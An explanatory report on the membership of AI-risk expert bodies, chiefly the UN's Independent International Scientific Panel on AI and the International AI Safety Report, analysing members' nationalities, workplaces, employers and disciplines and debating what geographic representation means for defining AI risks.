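# Who Sits on the Expert Bodies That Define AI Risk: Countries, Employers and Funders

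## Which bodies define AI risk, and why does it matter who sits on them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harm in many ways, and no government acts on all of them. To decide which deserve attention, officials rely on a few expert bodies: international panels that review the research, government institutes that test AI models, summits that end in joint declarations, and surveys of hundreds of specialists about what worries them. None of these can make binding rules, but they produce lists of risks, rankings and test results, and ministers are less likely to hear about a danger that appears in none of them. Critics have complained for several years that the people involved come from too few countries. Others reply that the evidence about AI systems doesn't depend on who reviews it.

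### What it means to define a risk

A finance minister in Nairobi or Lima might worry that AI could destroy jobs and that the country could come to rely on models owned by foreign companies. Whether either counts as an "AI risk" depends on decisions about scope, categories, ranking and testing.

The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, changed its scope between 2025 and 2026. The 2025 report (Bengio, 2025) had separate sections on labour markets and the "global AI R&D divide". The section on the divide warned that concentrating research in a few Western countries and China could deepen much of the world's dependence on them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed its focus to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of what the most capable systems can do. It kept a section on labour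 markets but no longer had separate sections on the divide, bias, privacy, copyright or the environment. The stated reasons were that uncertainty is greatest at the frontier and that the United Nations had meanwhile set up a panel to cover the broader range of issues.

The categories a body uses determine where a concern can appear. Both editions sort risks by how the harm comes about: malicious use, malfunction, or the "systemic" effects of wide deployment. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), called a complete list of AI risks for all time "a fool's errand" and sorted risks by who or what could be harmed. It lists jobs under individuals' life opportunities and "technological dependency" under the economy. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy uses another scheme, with four categories, which Okolo and Raji (2026) describe in *The Global Majority in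 International AI Governance*. One covers unemployment and unequal access to AI, and another, "risks to African values", includes the erosion of native knowledge and cultural identity.

Ranking risks requires a common scale, and the choice of scale affects the results. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks, including "inequality and unemployment", in a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The top level of the five-point severity scale, catastrophe, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. Most countries produce less than $100 billion in a year, so one of them could lose its entire annual output without reaching the financial threshold, though the same event might qualify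 through deaths or damage to institutions. Saeri and colleagues also asked about harm to AI systems themselves, but none of the scale's ten areas of harm directly covered it, and they left those ratings out of their main chart.

Testing favours risks that can be checked in a laboratory, such as whether a model helps a novice write malware, over risks that have no such test, such as a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. The language of the test also matters. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and safeguards may not fit local habits. Its example is a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. Testers who work only in English could miss such a scam.

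Evidence informs all of these choices without settling them. That leaves room for the judgement of whoever makes them.

### Four kinds of body

Scientific assessments gather published research and summarise it for governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. One such assessment, the International AI Safety Report, grew out of the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, led all three. The report makes no policy recommendations.

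The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI (the UN Advisory Body) worked from October 2023 until its final report in September 2024, and it recommended a standing scientific panel. The General Assembly created one, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), by consensus on 26 August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. Members serve for three years, and the co-chairs are Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. The UN Panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, and its next annual report is due in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the page for the United Nations' *Preliminary Report*.

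An assessment has influence because it serves as a common reference. All UN member states receive the UN Panel's findings at the same time, including states that cannot produce their own. The findings go to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum of governments and other interested parties that, like the Panel, has no power to regulate.

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models or study their risks. Britain set up the first in November 2023, and a year later several institutes formed an international network. The UK AI Security Institute says the network's purpose is to build internationally recognised ways of measuring what advanced AI can do. The word "safety" has since been dropped from some names. Britain's institute now has "Security" in its title, and a late-2025 UK Government press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations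 driven forward*, gives the network's new name as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Unlike panels, institutes can run their own experiments on models, but they rely heavily on the companies that develop the models. According to the United Nations report, government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

Summits bring ministers, companies and invited experts together for a few days. Summits in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and India (February 2026) followed the one at Bletchley Park in 2023. The host strongly influences the guest list and the theme, and the official titles have moved from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in India. Summit declarations are political statements with no legal force, but summits can also start other work. The governments at Bletchley started the International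 AI Safety Report, and its 2026 edition cites the Bletchley Declaration's remark about risks at the "frontier" of AI when explaining its narrower focus. The same declaration also mentioned human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The scope of the 2026 scientific review therefore depended partly on wording that governments agreed in 2023 and on a choice about which part of it to stress.

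Large expert surveys have the least formal standing, since no treaty or resolution obliges anyone to read them. They rank risks by priority, while the assessments mostly describe risks without ranking them. In the Delphi study, run in late 2025, the experts gave the highest expected severity to dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. An official deciding where to spend a limited budget can use such a ranking directly. The UN Advisory Body commissioned its own poll in May 2024. The organisers of any such survey choose the questions and decide whom to invite.

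### Two senses of representation

People can mean quite different things when they call a panel "representative". The usual terms come from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's book *The Concept of Representation* (1967). A body offers descriptive representation when its members resemble the people affected in some trait, such as nationality, sex or class. The classic statement of this ideal is John Adams's wish for an American assembly that would be a portrait of the people in miniature. A body offers substantive representation when its members' work advances the concerns of the people affected, whoever the members are. Pitkin objected that the descriptive view directs attention to who sits in a legislature and away from what it does.

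Her distinction also applies to expert panels, but members of the UN Panel, unlike legislators, serve in a personal capacity and have no constituents to consult or answer to. A Kenyan or Chilean member therefore has no duty to raise Kenyan or Chilean concerns and may not know what they are outside a particular discipline. A member's nationality can also differ from the country where they work. The UN Panel lists the computer scientist Hoda Heidari under Iran, while the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report listed her affiliation as Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Some limits apply regardless of who the members are. The General Assembly confined the UN Panel to non-military matters, so its preliminary report had to leave out autonomous weapons.

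Substantive representation can also occur where descriptive representation is weak. The 2025 section on the AI divide came from a writing group whose members mostly worked at universities and research organisations in North America and Europe. A group that included nominees of 30 governments commented on the text, but the published document does not show who wanted the section included.

### Global South and Global North

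Much of the dispute is about the "Global South", a loose label for developing countries, in contrast to the rich countries of the "Global North". The labels have little to do with latitude, since Australia counts as North. No authority keeps a universally accepted list, and the available substitutes were drawn up for other purposes.

One way to divide countries is by income. Bengio compared access to computing power in low- and middle-income countries with access in high-income ones, a division that the World Bank updates every year. Another way is by political grouping. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries at the UN, includes Chile, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, all of which the World Bank classes as high-income. A third is by membership of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), often a shorthand for the rich world.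 Adan points out in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* that the OECD members Mexico, Turkey, Colombia and Costa Rica typically count as Global South.

Okolo and Raji instead use "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities have been racialised as ethnic minorities. This definition depends on history, so it cannot be applied using a table of incomes.

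A figure for "Global South experts" means little without the name of the list used to define the South, because the choice of list changes the result. The UN Panel has one member each from Chile, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, so switching from the Group of 77 to the World Bank's list moves four of its 40 seats from South to North. China builds some of the world's most capable models, and both Adan and Okolo and Raji treat it as an exception. Counting China in the South makes the South as a whole look closer to the centre of AI development than most of its members are.

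### The claim and the objection

The UN Advisory Body argued for mixed membership by warning that, without inclusive representation, agendas could "miss the concerns of portions of humanity, who will nonetheless be affected". It had some grounds for this concern, since experts' worries in its poll varied by region and gender, and it found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, were party to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN.

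The claim holds only if experts from different places see the risks differently and changing who sits on a panel changes which risks it lists. The poll provides evidence only about whether experts differ, not about whether their differences survive the drafting, review and mandate of an actual panel.

Some arguments for broad membership would hold even if every possible panel wrote the same list of risks. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Adan argued that countries left out of early talks may later withhold their support or join a rival coalition, and that it is wrong to exclude most of the world from decisions that will affect it deeply. Adan also explained that policymakers like small forums because fewer parties reach agreement faster, a handful of countries host the leading developers, and rules agreed among those countries can spread. These reasons for small forums concern negotiation,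 whereas an expert panel reviews evidence.

The claim conflicts with an old principle, which the sociologist Robert Merton called universalism in 1942, that scientists should judge a statement on the evidence, regardless of who made it. For example, competent teams in Lagos and London should get the same answer about whether a model can find a flaw in a piece of software. On this view, the best panel is the most expert one, and balancing it by country risks making it worse. The UN Panel's mandate draws on the same principle. The United Nations report calls the panel "scientific, not political", and its members do not represent governments. Yet the United Nations also presents the panel as giving "historically underrepresented regions a voice in evidence-based assessments", and no nationality may have more than two members. If nationality made no difference to the content, that cap could still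 be worth having for fairness or trust, but it would not improve the science.

The principle works well for findings. It works less well for questions that no measurement can answer, such as whether a report on AI safety should have a chapter on the AI divide, or what dollar figure defines a catastrophe. Bias can also enter through the research itself, because even an impartial summary will have the same gaps as the literature it covers. The UN Panel found that evidence on AI's effects comes mainly from high-income, English-language settings, and that economic studies lean towards large firms and formal work.

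This last point is also a problem for advocates of inclusion, because a panellist from Dakar reads the same studies as everyone else. She may notice sooner what is missing, and she can insist that the panel acknowledge it in the report, but she cannot supply evidence that nobody has collected. If gaps in the research are the main problem, funding more studies in neglected countries might do more than changing who sits on the panel.

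## Where do the UN scientific panel's 40 members come from?

The General Assembly asked for a panel with "balanced geographic representation", and by one count it got one. The UN Panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two each. If members are counted by where they work, the United States has nine instead of two, and Africa has three instead of eight. Both counts are correct, and the panel is small enough to go through name by name to see how such counts are made and where they require judgement.

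### Nationality

The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists each member's name and country, with a short biography. If the listed country is taken as the member's nationality, 34 countries have one member and three have two. The think tank IISD published its own list of the same 37 countries when the Secretary-General announced the names in February 2026.

The number of countries on the panel doesn't measure how evenly they share the seats. The total would also be 37 if 36 countries had one member each and one country had four. The effective number of countries accounts for this, and is calculated as one divided by the sum of the squares of each country's share of the seats. For a panel of 40, this equals 1,600 (40 squared) divided by the sum of the squared seat numbers. The result is 40 if every member comes from a different country and 1 if they all come from the same one. Squaring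 gives more weight to countries with many seats, since one country with nine seats adds 81 to the sum, while nine countries with one seat each add only nine in total. Political scientists use the same formula to measure how fragmented a parliament is.

The nationalities of the UN Panel's 40 members are spread about as widely as if 35 countries had equal shares. Thirty-four countries have one member each and three have two, so the squares of these counts add up to 46. Dividing 1,600, the square of 40, by 46 gives about 34.8.

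This high figure partly reflects the cap of two members per nationality. The most concentrated panel it allows would have 20 countries with two members each, for an effective number of 20. The UN General Assembly resolution that set the cap, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), also allows no more than two members with the same affiliation but doesn't limit how many may work in one country.

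A member listed under one country may also have a second nationality. The United Nations lists the journalist Maria Ressa under the Philippines, while Columbia News' *Nobel Laureate Maria Ressa to Join SIPA Faculty* calls her Filipino-American. The coastal scientist Awa Bousso Dramé is listed under Cabo Verde but also has Senegalese nationality, according to OceanExpert's directory entry *Dr Awa Bousso DRAME* (2022). The resolution does not specify how its limit applies to people with two nationalities. If both nationalities counted, the United States would apparently have three members, one over the limit.

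### Place of work

Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, a column for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, counted the same 40 people by the country where they work. The United States has nine members, the United Kingdom four, Canada, China and Austria two each, and 21 other countries one each. The squares of these counts are 81 for the United States, 16 for the United Kingdom, a combined 12 for Canada, China and Austria, and a combined 21 for the rest. They add up to 130, and 1,600 (40 squared) divided by 130 is about 12.3.

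The number of countries falls by less than a third, from 37 to 26, but the effective number falls by almost two-thirds, mainly because nine members are in the United States.

Fifteen people account for the difference, and 14 of them work in the United States, Canada or western Europe. The exception is Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Among the 14, Adji Bousso Dieng, listed under Senegal, and Aleksandra Korolova, listed under Latvia, teach at Princeton. Alvitta Ottley, from Saint Kitts and Nevis, works at Washington University in St. Louis. Mennatallah El-Assady, from Egypt, works at ETH Zürich in Switzerland. Rita Orji, from Nigeria, works at Dalhousie University in Canada, and Tegawendé Bissyandé, from Burkina Faso, works at the University of Luxembourg.

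Kherroubi Garcia writes that the gains in other countries come mostly from Africa. That is true of the smaller gains, such as those of Canada, Kenya, Luxembourg and Switzerland, but of all 15 members who moved, six are African and five are European. Unlike Africa, Europe also attracts members from elsewhere. Three European members work in the United States and four members from other continents work in Europe, so Europe's total rises from 12 to 13. Five of the eight African members work on other continents, and no member from outside Africa works there.

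### Doubtful cases

Kherroubi Garcia published totals for each country but didn't list the members counted in each, so anyone checking the totals has to infer the assignments. The biographies on the UN page clearly place seven members in the United States and two in the United Kingdom. The published totals are nine and four, which match only if Ressa and Maximilian Nickel count as working in the United States, and Bilal Mateen and Dramé as working in the United Kingdom. All four assignments are defensible, but at least three of these members could reasonably have been assigned to a different country.

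Ressa runs the news site Rappler in the Philippines and is a professor at Columbia University in New York. Good News Pilipinas' *From newsroom to classroom* reported that she would keep working with Rappler after taking the Columbia post. Dramé completed a doctorate at University College London in 2025, according to Faculty for the Future's *Dr Awa Bousso Drame*, but OceanExpert lists her as working in Mindelo, Cabo Verde, and Dakar, Senegal. Mateen is listed under Pakistan, but PMAC's conference profile *Bilal Mateen* lists him under the United Kingdom. He is chief AI officer of PATH, a global health charity based in Seattle.

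Nickel, who is German, is a research director at Meta. He has been at the company's AI laboratory since 2016 and was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before that, according to his personal website, *Maximilian Nickel*. The UN page doesn't list the country where he works, but the United States is a reasonable guess given this history.

Two more members each have posts in two neighbouring countries. Johanna Pirker is a professor in both Munich, Germany, and Graz, Austria. Bernhard Schölkopf helped found the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany and is a professor at ETH Zürich in Switzerland. Kherroubi Garcia's totals add up only if Pirker is counted under Austria and Schölkopf under Germany.

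The usual way to handle such cases is to choose a rule, such as "main employer", and then repeat the calculation with the doubtful people moved. Counting Ressa under the Philippines and Dramé under Cabo Verde leaves the United States with eight members and the United Kingdom with three, and raises the effective number to 14.8. If Mateen is instead counted under the United States, because PATH has its head office there, the effective number falls to 11.3. The choice changes the exact figure, but all of these results are far below 34.8, so the classification of a few difficult cases can't explain the gap between nationality and workplace.

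Africa's total depends more on how members are assigned to regions. It rises from three to four if Dramé is counted there, and to five if Bissyandé is also counted there for co-founding an AI centre at Université Joseph Ki-Zerbo in Burkina Faso.

### Is Africa under-represented?

Judging whether eight of 40 seats is proportionate for a continent requires a comparison. The representation ratio divides a group's share of the seats by its share of some comparison total. A ratio of 1 means the group is represented proportionally, and a lower ratio means it has fewer seats than its share of that total.

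One way to assess a region's share of the seats is to compare it with the region's share of world population. *All countries*, from the French demographic institute INED, reproduces the United Nations' projections for 2026, which give Africa 1.585 billion of the world's 8.301 billion people, or 19.1%. Counted by members' nationality, Africa has 20% of the seats, about 1.05 times its share of world population.

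Whether Africa is underrepresented on the panel depends on the baseline. Seats proportional to population would give it between seven and eight of the 40, slightly fewer than the eight it has. Seats proportional to the number of UN member states would give it about 11, because it has 54 of the 193 states, or 28%. Africa's share of seats is 0.71 times its share of member states.

Counting members by where they are based removes the ambiguity. Three seats are 7.5% of the panel, which is 0.39 times the region's share of world population and 0.27 times its share of UN member states. Adding Dramé and Bissyandé raises these ratios to only 0.65 and 0.45.

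Repeating the population calculation for every region shows that Africa is not the only one with a low ratio. The regions follow the UN's demographic groupings, which put Türkiye and Israel in Asia, Russia in Europe, and Mexico in Latin America. The count by base uses the assignments that match Kherroubi Garcia's totals.

| Region | Share of world population | Members by nationality | Ratio | Members by base | Ratio |
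|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 19.1% | 8 | 1.05 | 3 | 0.39 |
| Asia | 58.6% | 12 | 0.51 | 9 | 0.38 |
| Europe | 9.0% | 12 | 3.35 | 13 | 3.63 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8.1% | 4 | 1.23 | 3 | 0.93 |
| Northern America | 4.7% | 3 | 1.60 | 11 | 5.86 |
| Oceania | 0.6% | 1 | 4.40 | 1 | 4.40 |

By nationality, Asia is the only region with fewer seats than its share of the world's population, and the limit of two members per nationality makes this hard to avoid. Forty seats for 8.3 billion people is one seat for every 208 million. At that rate, India and China, with more than 1.4 billion people each, would each have about seven seats, but the limit is two and India has only one.

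Ratios for small groups need some caution. Oceania's ratio of 4.40 is based on one Australian, Qinghua Lu, and a second member from the region would double it. Northern America's change from 1.60 to 5.86 is more reliable because it involves eight people, taking the region from three members to 11.

The right total to compare the panel's seats with depends on what the seats are for. Using population gives every person an equal claim to representation, while using the number of states gives every government an equal claim, as voting in the General Assembly does. Someone who thinks a scientific panel should mirror the world's scientists would use the number of AI researchers, which would favour countries with large research sectors. The resolution calls for geographical balance and for candidates from countries at different levels of technological development, but it doesn't specify which total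 to use when judging the result.

### Employers and disciplines

Going by the main job in each UN biography, 26 of the 40 members work at universities or academic research institutes, eight at companies, three at state bodies and one, Mateen, at a civil society organisation. The biographies of the other two, Carlos Coello Coello of Mexico and Haitao Song of China, name no current employer.

The three members at state bodies are Lu of CSIRO, Australia's national research agency; Jian Wang, who directs Zhejiang Lab in China; and Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a national programme. Counting only current jobs misses Wang's link to industry, as he also founded Alibaba Cloud, part of one of China's largest technology companies.

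The total of eight company members is uncertain because three of them could be classified differently. Ressa, the head of Rappler, could equally count as an academic or as part of civil society. The UN page lists Dramé as chief executive of CoastGIS, but Dramé's directory entry describes CoastGIS as a research institute. The third is Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank. Ukraine abstained when the General Assembly appointed the panel and objected to his links with a state-owned bank, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Moving all three to other categories would reduce the company total to five. The total could also be higher, since at least three of the academics helped found firms: Tuka Alhanai, Piotr Sankowski and Vukosi Marivate.

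Four of the panel's 40 members hold their primary positions at large American technology companies, according to Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a June 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The article doesn't name them, but four people on the roster fit: Tadesse at Microsoft, Nickel at Meta, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist of Salesforce, who is also a professor at Stanford. Oweke, who earlier represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls wide agreement among governments that the panel needed protection from the influence of big technology companies. Oweke doubts that governments can protect it with these four as members, and notes that some of the firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees.

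The four companies have one member each, which together make up a modest tenth of the panel. The limit of two members per affiliation still allows an industry to have many members if they work for different firms. The limit may already have affected how many members some universities have. Princeton has two, Dieng and Korolova, and so does ETH Zürich, if Schölkopf's post there counts. The limit does not cover looser ties, such as membership of ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers. Four of the 40 members belong to it, which a list of their separate employers would not show.

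Employers also complicate the count by base. Tadesse is counted under Kenya and Barral under France, although both work for American companies. Alhanai is counted under the United Arab Emirates, where she works at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus. Counting members by their employer's home country instead would add these three and Mateen to the nine already counted under the United States, giving it 13 members, about a third of the panel. The effective number of countries would drop to about 7.7, and Africa would have two members. This third count shows where employers are headquartered, but it is a weaker guide to what members know, since Tadesse presumably spends more time in Kenya than at Microsoft's head office.

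The panel's range of disciplines is narrower than its range of countries. Kherroubi Garcia found a clear bias towards computer science and engineering. He counted two members from physics and one each from philosophy, environmental science, psychology, English, law and medicine. If each member has one discipline, that leaves 32 members, nearly all in technical fields. ELLIS describes the members' expertise as running from machine learning and cybersecurity to public health, childhood development and human rights, and the panel does include all of those subjects.

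His tally includes no economist, although Teo was once chief economist of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. As with countries, the count depends on whether members are classified by training, past career or present job. Even if Teo is included, the panel has few economists for a body that has to assess AI's effects on jobs and inequality.

### Members who work abroad

People disagree about whether Dieng or Orji should count as African representation, and better data on where they work would not settle it.

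Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion* argues that developing countries appear to take part in the UN Panel through individuals who have moved abroad, while the countries' own universities and laboratories remain absent. The article, by a specialist in peaceful uses of nuclear technology who had worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency, compares the panel with that agency. Directors and senior officials from developing countries took part in the agency's decisions, yet many of their home countries had too few trained specialists to use nuclear science in medicine, farming or environmental protection. Talented people went to study and work in richer countries, and poor research funding, weak infrastructure and limited careers at home made it difficult to return.

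The article supports this by claiming that more than two-thirds of members come from the Global North or have a second nationality from there. The roster alone does not show this. If the South is defined as the Group of 77 plus China, which puts Mexico and Türkiye in the North, 21 of the 40 members come from the North. At least six of the other 19 would need a second, northern nationality to bring the share above two-thirds, and the article identifies none who have one. The claim does fit where members work, since 30 of the 40 are based outside the Group of 77 and China. The argument about absent institutions concerns workplaces, so this correction does not affect it.

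Kherroubi Garcia connects the drop in African members to the continent's "brain drain" and regards the concentration of power over AI in rich countries as a problem, but he thinks members who moved can benefit the panel. He argues that people who leave Senegal, Iran or Nigeria remain Senegalese, Iranian or Nigerian, and that living in two places gives them experience that colleagues who never moved lack. For instance, a researcher who grew up in Lagos and now works in Canada may notice that a study of AI in Canadian hospitals assumes reliable electricity, which a Canadian might overlook.

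Members vary in how closely they are tied to the countries listed beside their names. Bissyandé is a professor in Luxembourg and helped set up a research centre in Burkina Faso, so he has continuing ties to institutions in both countries. Ressa still runs a newsroom in the Philippines. PATH (2024) reported that Mateen worked with health ministries across Africa and Asia before becoming its chief AI officer, so he may know more about conditions there than his place of residence suggests. The short biographies of Dieng and Ottley mention no current work in their listed countries. They may well have ties there, but nationality alone is weak evidence of them, particularly for someone who left decades ago.

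Members who work in their home country may also have trained abroad. Coello Coello took his doctorate at Tulane University in New Orleans, and Juho Kim, who works at the South Korean university KAIST, took his at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Both count towards their own country under either method, though they trained in the same American system as many of their colleagues abroad.

The two views are compatible because they concern different benefits of having a seat. If a seat is mainly meant to bring knowledge of a place into the discussion, an emigrant with active ties can do that from Princeton or Zürich. If it is also meant to strengthen research in countries with little of it, the member's employer matters more, because colleagues and students there are the most likely to benefit from the member's new contacts and early knowledge of the evidence. Only two of the 40 members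 have their main post at an African university: Marivate at the University of Pretoria in South Africa, and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende at Makerere University in Uganda.

The panel's report cannot show whether members who moved abroad raise different points from those who stayed, because the United Nations published it in the name of all 40 as a "broad consensus". No member has to agree with every statement in it.

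## Who writes the International AI Safety Report, and who only advises on it?

Unlike the UN Panel, whose 40 members share responsibility for a single text, the International AI Safety Report divides its work among groups with unequal powers. The groups with the most power over the text are the least international. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, lists 92 authors. Of these, 24 either work at an institution outside Europe, the United States and Canada or sit on the advisory panel for a government outside that area. Only one of those 24 is among the 33 people who wrote the text.

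### Who decides what

The rules for the report are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a statement of principles and procedures from February 2024. They give the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, the final decision on the report's scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, including the wording. He also appoints the senior advisers, established researchers who offer the writers direction and support. The government wrote these rules for the first report, but in July 2025, with the second edition under way, it still said the panel would advise Bengio on that basis.

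The 2026 edition has two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who led the writing of the first edition, advised Bengio while the team planned the second and then stayed on as consultants.

Drafts go through two rounds of comment. Outside specialists read the early versions, then the senior advisers, the Expert Advisory Panel, and reviewers from companies and civil society read a combined draft. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the writing team had full discretion over the content and used this feedback "where appropriate", while the panel "provided technical feedback only".

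Governments choose the panel's members, but the panel cannot block anything. Under the 2024 rules it meets at least twice for each report, and the Chair and the secretariat try to bring its members to agreement. If they fail, the Chair decides. A member who still objects to the near-final version can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. Ireland's member did so in May 2024, calling the interim report's general tone "excessively negative" in a short dissent. The interim report had a section for differing views, but the contents pages of the two later editions list no such section.

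Under the rules, nominees of the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration comment on the report, which others write. Early publicity suggested a larger role for governments. In a UK government press release announcing the panel, Bengio said these countries would "all have a hand in its writing".

### The 2026 edition, tier by tier

The contributor list gives employers but not nationalities, so the table below groups people by the country of their institution, except panel members, who are grouped by the government that nominated them. "Elsewhere" means outside Europe, the United States and Canada, and includes Mexico, Türkiye and Israel.

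| Tier | Total | US | UK | Other Europe | Canada | Elsewhere | Not placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lead writers | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chapter leads | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Core writers | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing group | 24 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **All writers** | **33** | **11** | **11** | **5** | **2** | **1** | **3** |
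| Senior advisers | 24 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 32 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 19 | 3 |
| Civil society reviewers | 30 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 14 | 2 |
| Industry reviewers | 18 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Secretariat | 14 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The three writers not assigned to a country are Stephen Clare and Girish Sastry, who are independent, and Raymond Douglas of Telic Research, a small organisation whose location is unclear. Of the two unassigned advisers, one works for the IEEE, an engineering association with members worldwide, and the other for a group called AI Collaborative. The three unassigned panel members represent the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations.

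Of the 30 writers whose location is known, only Kwan Yee Ng works outside Europe, the United States and Canada. Ng is at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing. The four senior advisers based outside those regions are Teresa Ludermir in Brazil, Alvaro Soto in Chile, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both at Tsinghua University in China.

The effective number of countries for these 30 writers is 3.5, though the three unplaced writers could move it to between 3.3 and 4.2. The UN Panel's figure is 12.3 when its members are counted by the country where they work, so they are spread three to four times as widely as the report's writers.

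Counting the writers by nationality would probably show a more mixed group, as it did for the UN Panel, but that would require researching each writer separately.

### Employers

Eighteen of the 33 writers work at universities or research institutes such as Inria in France and the Alan Turing Institute in London. Twelve work at think tanks and other non-university research groups. Most of these groups, including Epoch AI, Apollo Research, SaferAI and Forethought, exist to study advanced AI, but Demos and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace have broader interests. Nicole Wheeler works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body that funds research, and the other two writers are independent.

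None of the writers lists a developer of leading AI models as an employer, whereas the UN Panel has members from Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind and Salesforce. Keeping developers' employees out of the writing roles avoids a conflict of interest, but it also leaves out people with first-hand knowledge of unreleased systems.

The think tanks matter because of what their researchers study. A researcher at an organisation founded to study catastrophic risks from AI has probably spent years on cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, and is less likely to have studied informal labour markets in West Africa. That expertise suits a report on the most capable systems, but it could also affect which gaps in the evidence the writers notice.

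### The advisory panel and the missing United States

The 29 countries on the panel in 2026 make up only 15% of UN member states, but they include China, India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, and so contain more than half the world's people. The number from the Global South depends on the list used:

- The World Bank classes 11 of the 29 as low- or middle-income, including Ukraine.
- The Group of 77 plus China accounts for 12, four of them high-income.
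- Adding Mexico and Türkiye brings that total to 14.

By any of these counts, the panel is far more mixed than the writing team. Its membership still reflects who attended the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, in Britain, because the rules gave a place to each country present. The rules also call for a review of membership after every summit. Since then, the OECD has joined and the United States has left, but no country has been added.

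Many of the panel's members are officials. In Bengio's January 2025 list, 16 of the 30 country nominees worked for ministries, state agencies or official advisers to government, and eight worked at universities or research institutes. Three came from companies, including Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, who represents Japan. The other three, from Indonesia, Rwanda and Ukraine, belonged to national AI centres or committees that don't fit neatly into any of these groups.

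Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce held the American seat on the panel advising Bengio in both 2024 and 2025. In July 2025 the official list still included an American, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department. That October, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) described a panel of 30 countries in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the first of two short updates. Bengio and colleagues gave the same figure in the second update in November. The February 2026 edition names 29 countries, with only the United States missing from the earlier 30.

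Bengio has said that the United States commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. It gave no public reason. It had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, so the decision may have had little to do with the report's content.

The American government withdrew from the panel, which could only comment on the report. American institutions still employ nine of the senior advisers and 11 of the writers, the same number of writers as Britain and more than any other country. Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the draft. India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria each have a nominee on the panel, but none of their institutions employs a writer. A country would probably influence the text more by having one researcher on the writing team than by having a seat on the panel.

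### Outside reviewers

The outside organisations that comment on the draft are more geographically spread than the writers. Of the 30 civil society reviewers in 2026, nine are in Europe, six in Asia, five in the United States, five in Australia and New Zealand, and three in Africa. The other two, the EON Institute and the HumAIne Foundation, are hard to assign to a region. "Civil society" here includes small charities as well as RAND, the Royal Society and NASSCOM, which represents India's technology industry.

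Ten of the 18 industry reviewers are based in Europe, the United States or Canada. Three are in Asia (G42 in the United Arab Emirates, and LG AI Research and Naver in South Korea), two are in Africa (Digital Umuganda in Rwanda and Qhala in Kenya) and one is in Australia. Deloitte operates worldwide, and HumAIn's location is unclear. Neither list includes an organisation that is clearly from Latin America.

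Africa has five reviewing organisations, and Australia and New Zealand together have six, although Africa has about fifty times as many people. This may be partly because reviewing requires staff with time to read a long technical draft in English. The published list is not enough to confirm this, because it omits organisations that declined or were not invited.

Five of the 30 civil society organisations that reviewed the report also employ one of its writers: Carnegie, SaferAI, the Alan Turing Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. These five may comment as frankly as the others, but the group brings fewer new perspectives than the length of the list suggests.

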